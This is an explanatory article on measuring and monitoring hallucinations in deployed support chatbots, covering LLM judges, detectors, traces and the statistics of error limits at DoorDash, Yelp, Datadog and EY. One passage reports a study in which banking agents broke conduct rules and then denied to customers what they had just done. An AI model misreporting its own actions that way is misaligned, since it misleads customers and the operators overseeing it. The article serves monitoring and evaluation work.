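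The judge should compare the reply with the original tool responses rather than with the case state. If the case state contains "refund issued" when the tool returned an error, a chatbot that repeats it will mislead the customer even though its reply matches the case state. Warne and colleagues include tool calls and responses in the inputs to their sample judge, so it could catch this error, but not one in the order system itself, such as an order marked "delivered" when the food never arrived.

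A chatbot's words can contradict its actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents and found 287 episodes in which an agent broke a conduct rule. In 26.1% of them, two LLM judges agreed that the agent had denied doing what it had just done. Typically, it processed a credit withdrawal after the allowed period and then told the customer that the period had expired. The scripted customer's follow-up message assumed a refusal, which may have encouraged the denial. The agent's reply matches the bank's policy, so a check against the policy alone would pass it.

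*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading a judge's results can be when it isn't given the actions. Mohammadi inserted errors into correct runs of a simulated support desk, including four kinds that left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these errors, depending on the kind. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical, so these rates don't show that it could detect the errors. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these errors and none of the 100 correct runs.

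Even a perfect comparison with the trace shows only whether the chatbot described its actions accurately. In the $18 case, the chatbot said it had applied credits. If the tool did record credits, the statement was true, and a hallucination test should pass it. Catching the mistake requires comparing the customer's choice with the tool call, preferably before the call goes through. Another of Gong and Bamba's samples, a conversation about missing food, passed the hallucination test but failed the test for following policy. That can happen when a chatbot accurately describes a refund it should not have given.

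### Is judging easier than answering?

Warne and colleagues argue that it makes sense to trust one language model to find another's mistakes because judging an answer is easier than producing one. A support chatbot has to make complicated decisions in many situations, while a judge answers one narrow question, such as whether the chatbot told the customer about all the options.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to several sources, including the difference between recalling a name and recognizing it in a list, and problems in computer science whose solutions are easier to check than to find. But *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that on two popular benchmarks, one of them in mathematics, judging a proposed answer was almost as hard for models as producing one. Judging is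 usually easier when the model has the correct answer to compare with.

For some questions, DoorDash's judge can compare the reply with something close to a correct answer. If the tool returned three options, the judge only has to check whether all three are in the reply. For other questions, it has to repeat much of the chatbot's work. In the simplified prompt that Warne and colleagues print, the judge has to decide whether the chatbot correctly followed the policy over a full conversation. To do that, it must work out which rules apply to the customer and what they require, and the chatbot may have made its mistake in that same step. If both models misread the same ambiguous sentence in the policy, the judge will approve the error.

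Someone also has to write down what counts as correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that, for automatic checks in general, verification takes little effort "only after the specification exists," and any weakness in the specification carries over into every later check. When Cursor's support bot invented a one-device rule, the company may have had no written policy for a judge to check it against.

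*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a task much like the broad version of DoorDash's question. Yang and colleagues generated 318 customer service conversations, averaging about 17 turns, in which the agent broke some of its guidelines. GPT-5 caught between 78% and 84% of the violations, depending on the industry, but it got every turn right, including which guideline applied, in only 28% to 47% of conversations. The test is harder than ordinary support traffic because Yang and colleagues deliberately kept violations that another judge had missed. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model.

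Better chatbots may not make judging easier, either. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that how well a judge detects errors depends partly on the ability of the model that made them, and that a larger judge sometimes does no better than a smaller one when the answers come from a strong model. Warne and colleagues' argument therefore works best for narrow questions when the judge has the relevant evidence. An operator can split a policy into such questions but still has to measure how well the judge answers each one.

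### Calibrating the judge against people

DoorDash does measure this before relying on a judge. People label a sample of conversations as pass or fail. The judge grades the same conversations, and the team calculates its precision, recall and F1 score, which combines the first two. Engineers then read the judge's explanations for grades that differ from the human labels, rewrite the judge's prompt and run the judge again until precision and recall are high enough.

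An LLM judge can fail on a question that people find clear. In *PROBE* (2026), two annotators labeled 208 cases in which a chatbot might have broken one of four policies, and disagreed on one case. The judge agreed with them about as often as expected by chance, which nobody could have learned from reading its prompt.

The human labels need checking too. Miao and Song (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a related DoorDash project that grades restaurant search results. A group from several departments reviewed 35 cases and decided that the original human rating was wrong in 19. For "vanilla coffee," for instance, a rater had approved a café that sold only vanilla milk. The team now calibrates its LLM judge against labels that people have discussed and agreed on. It also replaced a relevance score with several yes/no questions, which reduced disagreement between the judge and people. Many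 of the judge's failures came from missing information, such as the prices of individual dishes.

Small samples also make the judge's recall hard to measure. Suppose people label 200 conversations and find 20 hallucinations, and the judge catches 18 of them. Its recall is 90% in the sample, but the true figure could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. Rewriting the prompt to fix those 20 cases also makes the result look better than it would on new ones. The usual remedy is to reserve some labeled conversations for a final test, a step that Warne and colleagues do not mention.

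### What the 90% figures leave out

DoorDash has not published how often its chatbots hallucinated before or after either improvement. A 90% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of conversations to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%. Out of 5,000 conversations a day, 50 would still contain a hallucination in the first case and five in the second. The accounts also omit the number of conversations behind each 90% figure and the precision and recall of the judges.

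The judge's accuracy matters because engineers kept changing the 2026 chatbot until the judge found fewer errors. If there were 100 hallucinations and the judge could detect 80, reducing those 80 to 8 would register as a 90% improvement. But if the other 20 remained, the total would have fallen from 100 to 28, a 72% improvement. Monitoring live conversations wouldn't reveal the difference, because DoorDash uses the same evaluations there. To measure the actual improvement, human reviewers would have to grade a random sample of conversations from before and after the change without knowing which was which.

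DoorDash's simulator can run more than 200 conversations in under five minutes, while the 175 live conversations in Gong and Bamba's comparison took seven hours to collect. But a run of 200 can easily miss a rare error. Warne and colleagues mention a pass rate of 99.9% as a possible target for serious problems. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, or roughly 75 minutes at the same speed. The judge must also have a very low false alarm rate, because one that wrongly failed 1% of sound conversations would give even a perfect chatbot a pass rate of about 99%.

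False alarms also add up across tests, and DoorDash's suite has grown to more than 50 evaluations. If 50 of them applied to every conversation and each wrongly failed 2% of flawless conversations, independently of the others, only 36% of flawless conversations would pass them all. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* recommends three to five well-calibrated judges over 20 to 30 noisy ones. A large suite is more manageable if each team uses only the tests relevant to its feature and watches them separately, as Gong and Bamba describe DoorDash doing.

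It is also unclear whether DoorDash still runs the 2024 blocking check. The 2026 accounts describe tests before release and monitoring afterward, but don't mention a check that blocks individual replies.

### Yelp's more restricted chatbot

The business review site Yelp described a simpler approach in *Beyond the Menu Tree* (2026). A language model sorts each question into one of five categories. For general questions, the chatbot writes an answer from Yelp's roughly 370 help articles. Questions about canceling a service or about reviews get a prewritten reply, because Yelp considers the financial and legal risks high. For refunds, the chatbot guides the user through submitting a request form. For billing questions, it shows the user's current billing details.

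Yelp's model often invented links, so software confirms that every link in an answer comes from one of the retrieved articles. This check is exact and takes little compute, but it doesn't test whether the sentence next to the link is correct, so it would have passed Air Canada's reply about bereavement fares. Yelp does not describe an LLM judge that checks whether answers are grounded. It also reloads its articles every day, which reduces the risk of answering from an old policy.

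In a randomized comparison, the new chatbot resolved twice the share of questions that the old one did, and its search puts the right article in the top five for about 94% of test questions. Neither figure measures how often the answers are wrong. A customer who believes a false answer may leave satisfied, and the question may then count as resolved.

The prewritten replies prevent a model from inventing a cancellation policy, as long as questions are sorted correctly. If the model mistakes a question about canceling for a general one, the customer gets a freely written answer on a subject Yelp wanted to keep away from the model. Yelp can test for this with a list of cancellation questions in many wordings, which is much easier than judging whole conversations. But prewritten replies also make the chatbot less useful. DoorDash's chatbot can settle a complaint about missing food within the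 conversation, while a Yelp customer who wants a refund still has to fill out a form.

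## Datadog: judging answers against retrieved documents and recording the result

DoorDash and Yelp built their own checks, but other companies buy one from a vendor such as Datadog, whose software monitors customers' applications and alerts them to problems. Its hallucination detector compares an answer with the documents the application retrieved and attaches the result to the trace, the record of how the application handled that request. Eom and Biswas write in *Detect hallucinations in your RAG LLM applications with Datadog LLM Observability* that it can flag a hallucination within minutes. The user has usually read the answer by then, so the detector is useful for alerting the company to hallucinations, not for blocking them.

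### How the judge works

*Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier, explains Datadog's method. An LLM judge receives the user's question, the retrieved passages and the answer. It treats the passages as correct, so it can't detect that a refund policy in them is out of date.

The judge fills in a form that lists every point on which the answer and the passages disagree. For each point, it quotes the relevant words from both texts, then labels the point a contradiction (an intrinsic hallucination, such as "60 days" instead of 30) or an unsupported claim (an extrinsic one, such as free return postage). The judge can also label a point an agreement if the quotes show no conflict after all. Ordinary code then uses the form to determine whether to flag the answer.

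Forcing a model to write in a strict format can make it reason worse, so Datadog splits the work into two calls. In the first, the judge fills in the form as free text, with instructions to criticize its own reasoning and consider other interpretations. In the second, a smaller model converts that text into the fixed format the code needs. The prompt labels the passages "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer" to make clear which text is the authority.

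According to Datadog's *LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluator Templates*, the detector always flags contradictions, but customers choose whether it also flags unsupported claims. Ignoring unsupported claims makes sense when an application may use outside knowledge, but it would be a bad choice for a support chatbot. The one-device rule that Cursor's chatbot invented may not have contradicted any document, so a detector that flags only contradictions could have missed it.

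According to the same documentation, the detector does not run if the field for the retrieved text is empty. That field may be empty because the search found nothing, and a model that answers anyway is relying on its training data or guessing. These answers are not flagged, so a chart of flags does not distinguish them from answers that passed. An operator should count them separately, or use a simple rule to flag any policy statement made without a retrieved document.

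### What the test results mean

Biswas and Vernier tested the method with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two public test sets, HaluBench and RAGTruth. Many of the wrong answers in HaluBench came from asking a model to alter correct ones. For RAGTruth, people labeled errors that models made without being asked to, while answering questions, summarizing articles and turning data into text. Datadog's judge had 87% precision and 82% recall on HaluBench, and 79% precision and 83% recall on RAGTruth.

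Datadog also ran GPT-4o with a prompt from Patronus AI, another company that makes hallucination detectors. On RAGTruth, that prompt had higher precision (91%) but lower recall (68%) than Datadog's. On HaluBench, it did slightly better overall. Telling a judge to search for every disagreement seems to make it find more errors but raise more false alarms.

The judge's precision would be lower than 79% in most applications, because hallucinations are unusually common in RAGTruth. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used 2,675 RAGTruth responses, of which 943 (35%) contained a hallucination. If the share was the same in Datadog's test, its judge wrongly flagged about 12% of the responses without hallucinations. At that rate, its precision would be about 12% in an application where 2% of answers contain a hallucination.

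Liu and colleagues independently tested newer judges on the same data, but did not test Datadog's product. They compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with "decision models," which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing text. The table applies each judge's results to 10,000 answers of which 200 are wrong. The false alarm rates for the two GPT-4o rows are estimates from the published precision and recall.

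| Judge | Recall | False alarm rate | Answers flagged | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Datadog's prompt | 83% | 12% | about 1,350 | 167 |
| GPT-4o, Patronus AI's prompt | 68% | 4% | about 520 | 136 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 29% | about 3,010 | 188 |
| Jev (decision model) | 79% | 14% | about 1,570 | 159 |
| Perplexity Decider (decision model) | 69% | 3% | about 450 | 137 |

GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider have almost the same balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated answers and the share of sound answers that a judge classifies correctly. But at two minutes per flagged answer, reviewing GPT-6 Sol's flags would take about 100 hours, and reviewing Perplexity Decider's would take about 15. Reviewers would find 51 more wrong answers in the extra 85 hours. That might be worth it for medical notes but probably not for questions about headphones.

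A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. GPT-6 Sol found more errors than GPT-4o using Datadog's prompt, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, so a prompt like Datadog's might have helped. Some of the false alarms may also be real errors that the human labelers missed.

The wording of the question matters for decision models too. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would score 50%. On RAGTruth, Jev scored 79% with a generic question and 88% with one about faithfulness to the source. In a version with longer conversations, Jev also flagged a reply that mentioned an invented report only to retract it, because the question's wording led it to count the earlier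 mistake.

Datadog's customers choose which model acts as the judge, so none of these rows predicts what a particular customer will get.

### Cheaper detectors

Entailment classifiers are small models that estimate whether one text follows from another. The best known is Vectara's HHEM, which takes up 439 megabytes and can check a text of about 1,500 words in 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang, Wang and Meng, 2025) reports that HHEM judged a set of short answers in 10 minutes, while a method that looked up and verified facts in several steps took about 8 hours. HHEM caught 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound answers.

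HHEM caught only 32% of the summaries that contained hallucinations. It gives the whole text one score, so a single false sentence among several true ones barely lowers the score. Zhang, Wang and Meng broke the summaries into segments and flagged any summary with a low-scoring segment. Recall rose to 54%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 21% to 31%, because each extra segment is another chance to flag an accurate summary by mistake.

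Other developers train a model specifically to detect hallucinations. LettuceDetect, for example, marks the individual words that the source does not support, so a reviewer can go straight to the suspicious phrase. These models take little compute to run, but training them requires thousands of labeled examples.

Entity matching checks the names, numbers and other specific details in an answer. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called EAEV, which extracts each detail, finds the most relevant piece of the retrieved text, and compares the two on wording, meaning and numbers. It then repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing the best piece of evidence or the punctuation, because a coincidental match is more likely than a real one to disappear. The final detector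 is a language model trained to reproduce these results. Its AUROC on RAGTruth was between 82% and 88%, depending on the model.

One example shows why checking numbers against the retrieved text is not enough. The text gives the height of Masherbrum as 7,821 meters and that of Khunyang Chhish as 7,823. The answer repeats both heights correctly but names Masherbrum as the taller mountain. EAEV found the faulty sentence and marked "Masherbrum" as unsupported, but it also marked "7821 m," which would have sent a reviewer to check a correct number. EAEV is also slow. It took about 37 seconds per answer in a test of 50 answers, though this was seven times faster than a method that has the model answer repeatedly and compares the results.

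The last group of detectors uses activations, the internal numbers a language model produces as it reads text, which partly reflect how it relates each word to the others. The companies behind closed models don't share these numbers, so Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, had a small open model read the source, question and finished answer, then trained a classifier on its activations. The most useful signal was how much of the model's attention went to the source while it read the answer. On RAGTruth, the best version for each of seven open models had an AUROC between 81% and 84%, and the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, did nearly as well as one eighteen times larger. An operator can therefore run such a detector on modest hardware, without sending customers' conversations to another company.

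### Why scores fall on new material

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) tested several detectors on the same datasets. The table shows their AUROC scores. An asterisk marks scores where the developers trained or adjusted the detector on other examples from the same dataset.

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 72% | 61% | 60% |
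| MiniCheck-7B | 63% | 83% | 72% |
| LettuceDetect | 92%* | 66% | 61% |
| HDM-2-3B | 88%* | 75% | 70%* |

A buyer who looks at results from only one dataset could easily pick the wrong detector. LettuceDetect does extremely well on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about as well as HHEM on other data. MiniCheck, a larger model trained to check statements against documents, is the worst of the four on RAGTruth and the best on RAGognize.

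Ridder and colleagues also built their own detector into a small open model. It had the highest average score, but its score also fell, from 95% on RAGognize, which they created, to 73% on HDM-Bench.

Document length explains part of the problem. Singh and colleagues cut their training documents off at 1,200 characters, but documents in LLM-AggreFact, a dataset they kept for the final test, average about 3,000. AUROC fell from about 81% on RAGTruth to about 75% on LLM-AggreFact, and some signals reversed, so values that had suggested a sound answer now suggested a hallucination. A detector trained on short web passages is likely to be less reliable on a company's 40-page manuals.

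Artificial errors are also easier to find than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that got an F1 score of 99.6% on hallucinations that a model had written on request, but 66% to 69% on naturally occurring ones. A model asked to hallucinate seems to leave patterns that a classifier can learn without comparing the answer with its source. Vendors' results on artificial errors are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform in use.

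Datasets also define hallucination differently. Chen and colleagues accept some supplementary statements that are not in the source, while a strict bank might want to flag every one. If a detector is trained on one definition, some of its results will count as mistakes under the other, even if it interprets both the source and the answer perfectly.

These problems affect an LLM judge less because an operator can state the definition in the prompt and doesn't have to train the judge on one kind of document. Chen and colleagues found that a basic judge did about as well as more specialized detectors. A judge still needs testing on the application's own answers, since AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on one company's documents may give 15% on another's.

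### Telling a search error from a writing error

An engineer can see from a flag that an answer conflicts with its sources, and can use the trace to help find out why. Eom and Biswas show an answer that gives the fee for returning a couch as $50, although the retrieved text lists it as $200. A trace of such a request might contain the following details, which are invented for illustration:

| Step | What to record | Example |
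|---|---|---|
| Question | Customer's words, time, application version | "What does it cost to return a couch?" |
| Search | Search text, and each passage's name, version and rank | 1. Furniture returns, version 4; 2. Parcel returns, version 9 |
| Model input | Instructions and passages exactly as sent | "Furniture returns cost $200." "Returns cost a flat $50." |
| Answer | Text and model version | "Returning a couch costs a flat $50." |
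| Check | Judge's model and prompt version, verdict, quotes | Contradiction: "$50" against "$200" |

The furniture passage reached the model, so the search worked, but the model used the wrong fee. The engineer might add a title to each passage in the model's input, since "Returns cost a flat $50" doesn't show that the fee applies only to parcels.

Now suppose the model's input contained only the parcel passage. The answer would match its source, and the judge would probably pass it. If a customer complained, the engineer would look for the furniture passage in the search results. If it is there, the software dropped it before calling the model, perhaps to save space. If it isn't, the engineer can repeat the search and look further down the list. If the passage ranks ninth and the application uses only the first five, that suggests a ranking problem. If it never appears, it may be missing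 from the index.

The trace has to record the search results and the model's input separately, or the engineer can't tell whether the search missed a passage or the software dropped it. It also has to record the version of each document, or an engineer who opens the furniture page in March can't tell what was on it in January.

This kind of detector therefore mainly catches mistakes made in writing the answer. If the search consistently returns the wrong page, the dashboard can still show few flags. The team needs to measure the search separately, for example with Yelp's metric, the share of test questions for which the right article is in the top five results.

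### A common format for traces

An application may combine a search engine, a model and a monitoring tool from different companies, each with its own names for these records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for recording what software does, including a set for generative AI. The conventions divide a trace into spans, each recording one step. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a call to a model. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.38 of the conventions added a record for evaluation results and version 1.40 added a span for document searches.

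Together these cover most of the couch example. OpenTelemetry has a field for retrieved documents and another for the model that actually produced the response, which can reveal that a provider has switched versions. The evaluation record has fields for a score and an explanation, but a judge such as Datadog's has to supply them because OpenTelemetry doesn't do the evaluating, as TrueFoundry, another vendor, points out.

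The conventions are still changing. Greptime reported that they had only "Development" status in May 2026. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, they now have their own repository, and TrueFoundry describes the current version as unreleased. Teams can use them, but a renamed field could leave part of a dashboard empty after an update, and an empty hallucination chart is easy to misread as showing that there were no hallucinations.

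### Logs and privacy

TrueFoundry notes that recording the text of prompts and answers is optional under these conventions because the text is often sensitive. An application with the default settings may record that a search took 80 milliseconds and the answer used 200 tokens, but not what either contained. OpenObserve, also a monitoring vendor, points out that an engineer can usually fix a slow database query without seeing the data, but has to read a bad answer to understand it.

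Support conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details. The judge receives these details and may run on another company's servers. Datadog's record of a flagged answer includes the disputed words and can include information about the user.

Some of this is avoidable. The trace can store the name and version of a help article instead of its text, as long as the company keeps old versions. Software can replace names and account numbers before saving a conversation, but it shouldn't remove every number, because then nobody could check the $50. The company can keep full conversations for a short time, and verdicts and document versions for longer.

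Along with the text of flagged answers, reviewers need the text of a random sample of unflagged ones so they can find what the detector misses.

### Pre-screens and sampling

Running a strong judge on every answer costs little at moderate volumes. By Liu and colleagues' figures, GPT-6 Sol cost about $4.10 per 1,000 RAGTruth responses and Perplexity Decider about 3 cents. For 10,000 similar answers a day, that is $41 or 34 cents, and even $41 is much less than 100 hours of reviewing flags would cost. At a million answers a day, GPT-6 Sol would cost $4,100 daily, which could justify a cheaper first check.

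The simplest pre-screens are rules, such as Yelp's check on links, followed by small classifiers and decision models. If only the answers that a pre-screen flags go to the strong judge, any hallucination it misses goes undetected, as with DoorDash's similarity test.

Liu and colleagues instead had the best decision model read everything and pass on only the answers it was least sure about. This improved on the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points for three of the five kinds of hallucination they studied, and matched or beat GPT-6 Sol at 1% to 3% of its cost. They chose the settings on the same data they used for the results, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The models' confidence was also only a moderately good guide to which of their verdicts were right.

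For monitoring, a pre-screen can set the share of answers that people review, with some unflagged answers still included. Suppose Perplexity Decider flags 450 of 10,000 answers, and people review all 450 plus a random 500 of the remaining 9,550. Each answer in the random sample represents about 19 unflagged answers. If reviewers find 137 wrong answers among the flagged ones and 3 in the sample, those 3 represent about 57, so the estimated total is 194 wrong answers and the detector's recall is about 71%. Both estimates are imprecise because the sample contains only three errors. Reviewing all 950 answers would take about 32 hours, which is more realistic monthly than daily.

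### Reading the dashboard

Datadog's dashboard shows how many hallucinations the detector has flagged over time. The share of answers flagged is not the share that are wrong, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, then

flag rate = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

true rate = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

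If a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate flags 6.7% of answers, the true rate of wrong answers is (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. If it flags 8.4%, the true rate is 4%. A rise of about a quarter in the flagged rate on the dashboard therefore reflects a doubling in the rate of wrong answers.

A less accurate detector makes the change even harder to see. Based on the estimates for Datadog's GPT-4o judge, if the share of wrong answers rose from 2% to 4%, the flag rate would rise from about 13.4% to 14.9%, which most people would take for ordinary variation.

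Random variation is also a problem. If the detector flags 67 of 1,000 sampled answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 3.8%. With 10,000 answers, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.6%. These ranges hold only if the operator knows the detector's recall and false alarm rate exactly.

The false alarm rate matters most when errors are rare. If the detector flags 6.7% of answers and its false alarm rate is 4%, not 5%, the estimated share of wrong answers rises from 2% to 3.1%. If the false alarm rate is 6%, the estimate falls to 0.8%. Measuring a 5% false alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 sound answers with human labels, far more than most teams have. The formula is therefore more useful for judging how large a change might be than for reporting an exact error rate. A negative result means that the false alarm rate is lower than the operator thought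 or that the result reflects sampling error.

### When the detector itself changes

The formula also assumes that recall stays the same. Suppose a company upgrades its chatbot's model, and the new model makes fewer obvious mistakes but more subtle ones. The true error rate rises from 2% to 4%, while the detector's recall falls from 90% to 47.5%. The detector now correctly flags 1.9% of all answers and wrongly flags another 4.8%. The total is still 6.7%, so the dashboard shows no change even though the error rate has doubled.

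A fall in recall can also make the answers seem to have improved. If the true rate of wrong answers stays at 2% but recall drops from 90% to 60%, the flag rate falls to 6.1%. Using the old 90% in the formula would then give an estimate of only 1.3% wrong answers.

Recall can change when the application gets a new model, longer documents or questions about a new product. It can also change when the provider updates the judge's model, even if the application stays the same, so the trace should include the versions of both models.

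The safeguard that takes the least work is a fixed set of known hallucinations, which the team runs through the detector after every change to the judge. These should preferably come from complaints and human reviews rather than a model, because artificial errors are easy to detect. A fixed set can't show whether the chatbot has started making new kinds of mistakes, so people also have to keep labeling random recent answers, including unflagged ones, as DoorDash's reviewers did. After a model upgrade, the team should treat the old recall figure as out of date until people have labeled a new sample.

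### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

Many organizations lack the labels this requires. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists missing ground truth, meaning reliable examples of correct answers, among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

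They held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the papers by theme. The result is a good list of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how many companies monitor their applications or which methods work best.

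Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operational:** whether its infrastructure provides consistent service.
- **Human factors:** whether it is transparent to people and produces good-quality output.
- **Security:** whether it is protected against attacks and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
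- **Large-scale impacts:** how it affects people and society more widely.

Hallucinations fall under several monitoring categories rather than one of their own. Measuring their rate fits best under functionality, but explaining them requires traces from operational monitoring, and a court order like the one against Google makes a repeated false claim a compliance matter. A company that gives these jobs to separate teams may find that nobody has all the evidence about a particular wrong answer.

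Several of the gaps concern the calculations above. Participants asked whether teams had established baselines before launch, and wanted thresholds for when a change should trigger a review. They found it hard to detect gradual declines in performance. One called measuring and recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored." A dashboard that shows 6.7% without a range around it omits this uncertainty.

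Participants also had trouble collecting logs from systems spread across many servers, such as those that run the search in one place and the model in another. They worried about the cost of monitoring and about how to review logs without invading users' privacy.

User surveys don't reliably catch wrong answers. Participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy, and a customer who believes a wrong answer may be happy with it.

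## EY: limits on errors in internal knowledge tools

Participants in NIST's workshops wanted thresholds for when a monitoring result should trigger a review. EY, a global accounting and consulting firm, has suggested some. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, gives example limits on unsupported claims for AI tools in three of the firm's businesses.

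| | Unsupported claims per 1,000 outputs | Sources | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | fewer than 1 | at least 98% of outputs show source information | correction within 24 hours |
| Tax | up to 5 | no percentage given | a person reviews every flagged output within 12 hours |
| Consulting | up to 10 | at least 90% of outputs show their source | depends on the policy for abstaining |

The title of EY's table calls these figures "hypothetical," and the paper doesn't report how often EY's tools make mistakes. A company that adopts similar limits needs to know whether it can check that its tools meet them. Consulting has the loosest limit partly because experts interpret the outputs, which assumes that the experts notice errors.

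### Eight types of failure

Shoeibi and colleagues sort hallucinations into eight types and suggest remedies for them.

| Failure | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Different answers to the same question | compare several answers, standardize prompts |
| Overconfident tone | confidence scores, abstention |
| Wrong numbers | calculators and database queries |
| Percentages or totals with no source | require a source, block the claim if there is none |
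| Misread policies, including ignored exceptions | check claims against the text, human review |
| Invented companies, transactions or facts | look up names in a database |
| Outdated references | version control, validity dates |
| Invented references | require a source, human review |

The paper uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently from most of the literature. EY calls a hallucination intrinsic if it comes from the model's own reasoning or training, and extrinsic if it misstates something outside the model, including any document the user supplied. In one example, a model summarizes an article about US regulators approving an Ebola vaccine as saying they rejected it. EY classes this as extrinsic, but most researchers would call it intrinsic because it contradicts the source. A team that combined EY's counts with another company's could therefore count the same error under opposite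 labels. "Contradicts the source" and "not in the source" are safer labels.

### Enforcing the source rule

EY's strictest rule is that every factual statement must link to an authoritative source. If there is none, the tool should abstain and pass the case to a person.

The example limits are looser than this rule. They would allow 20 of 1,000 audit outputs to lack source information, but less than one unsupported claim across all 1,000. Both limits can be met only if those 20 outputs contain no factual claims, or if someone has found support for the claims elsewhere.

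Telling a model to cite everything can also produce citations that are false or hard to check. In a month-long pilot at the financial information company Bloomberg, 55 employees in operations, legal, support and other roles put about 4,000 questions to an internal RAG assistant. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *EvidenT* that the assistant sometimes invented links or cited real documents that didn't contain the statement attributed to them. Other citations were correct but pointed to documents so long that employees struggled to find the relevant passage.

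Kabra and colleagues then tested two open models on about 500 of these questions. When they asked the smaller model to cite sources as it wrote, 31% of its answers contained invented links. When they required a citation after every sentence, the figure rose to 54%. For the larger model it rose from 18% to 23%.

Their solution checks the evidence before the model writes the answer. The model copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents. Ordinary code then calculates what share of each passage's five-word sequences appears in the document it supposedly came from. The code keeps the whole passage if the share is above 70%, and only the matching part if it is lower. If nothing matches, the code looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and either corrects the link or drops the passage. A second call to the model writes the answer from the remaining text.

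With this method, neither model generated a made-up link. The share of the larger model's answers that cited at least one document chosen by Bloomberg's experts rose from 73% to 93%.

However, a passage containing a wrong number can still pass the 70% threshold. A wrong number in the middle of a passage changes only five of its five-word sequences, so a passage of 21 words or more would still score above 70%, and the code would keep it. Models seldom make mistakes when copying text exactly, but the number check suggested for DoorDash's chatbot would be useful here too.

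### Testing whether a tool meets a limit

The true rate of invented links could still be above zero when a check of 500 answers finds none. Kabra and colleagues put the upper bound at 0.6%, which matches a short calculation. If a share *p* of outputs contain an error, the chance of finding none in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*, or 0.6% for 500 answers.

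By this rule, showing that a tool meets EY's limits requires about 3,000 error-free outputs in audit, 600 in tax and 300 in consulting. At two minutes per output, the audit sample would take 100 hours to review. Checking every statement in a long memo could easily take 15 minutes, and at that rate the audit sample would take 750 hours.

If reviewers find errors, they need a larger sample to show that the tool meets the same limit:

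| Errors found | Audit | Tax | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 600 | 300 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 950 | 470 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 1,260 | 630 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 1,550 | 780 |

For example, one error in 3,000 audit outputs gives a best estimate of 0.33 per 1,000, well within the limit. But the upper bound is 1.6 per 1,000, so the team can't rule out that the tool exceeds the limit. The team would need to find at least seven errors to show with similar confidence that it does, and one to six errors would be inconclusive.

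A tool that meets the audit limit can easily fail to produce an error-free sample. If its true error rate is 0.5 per 1,000, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that 3,000 outputs will contain no errors.

The team should decide on the sample size and the permitted number of errors before starting, because adding outputs until the tool passes raises the chance of wrongly passing it. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 error per 1,000 outputs. After finding one error in 3,000 outputs, the team extends the sample to 4,740 and passes the tool if it finds no more. This raises the chance of wrongly passing the tool from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions raise it more.

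These figures also assume that reviewers find every error. If they find 80%, the audit limit requires 3,750 clean outputs instead of 3,000. The figures assume that errors occur independently as well, but one outdated tax table can cause errors in every answer on a subject. A sample from a quiet week might miss that subject, so reviewers should sample across topics and over time.

A model upgrade or a major change to the documents makes the old result unreliable, and few companies could review 3,000 audit memos after every upgrade. Companies can realistically verify the consulting limit, and perhaps the tax limit. A limit as strict as the one for audit is more useful as a target, or as a reason to have a person check every output.

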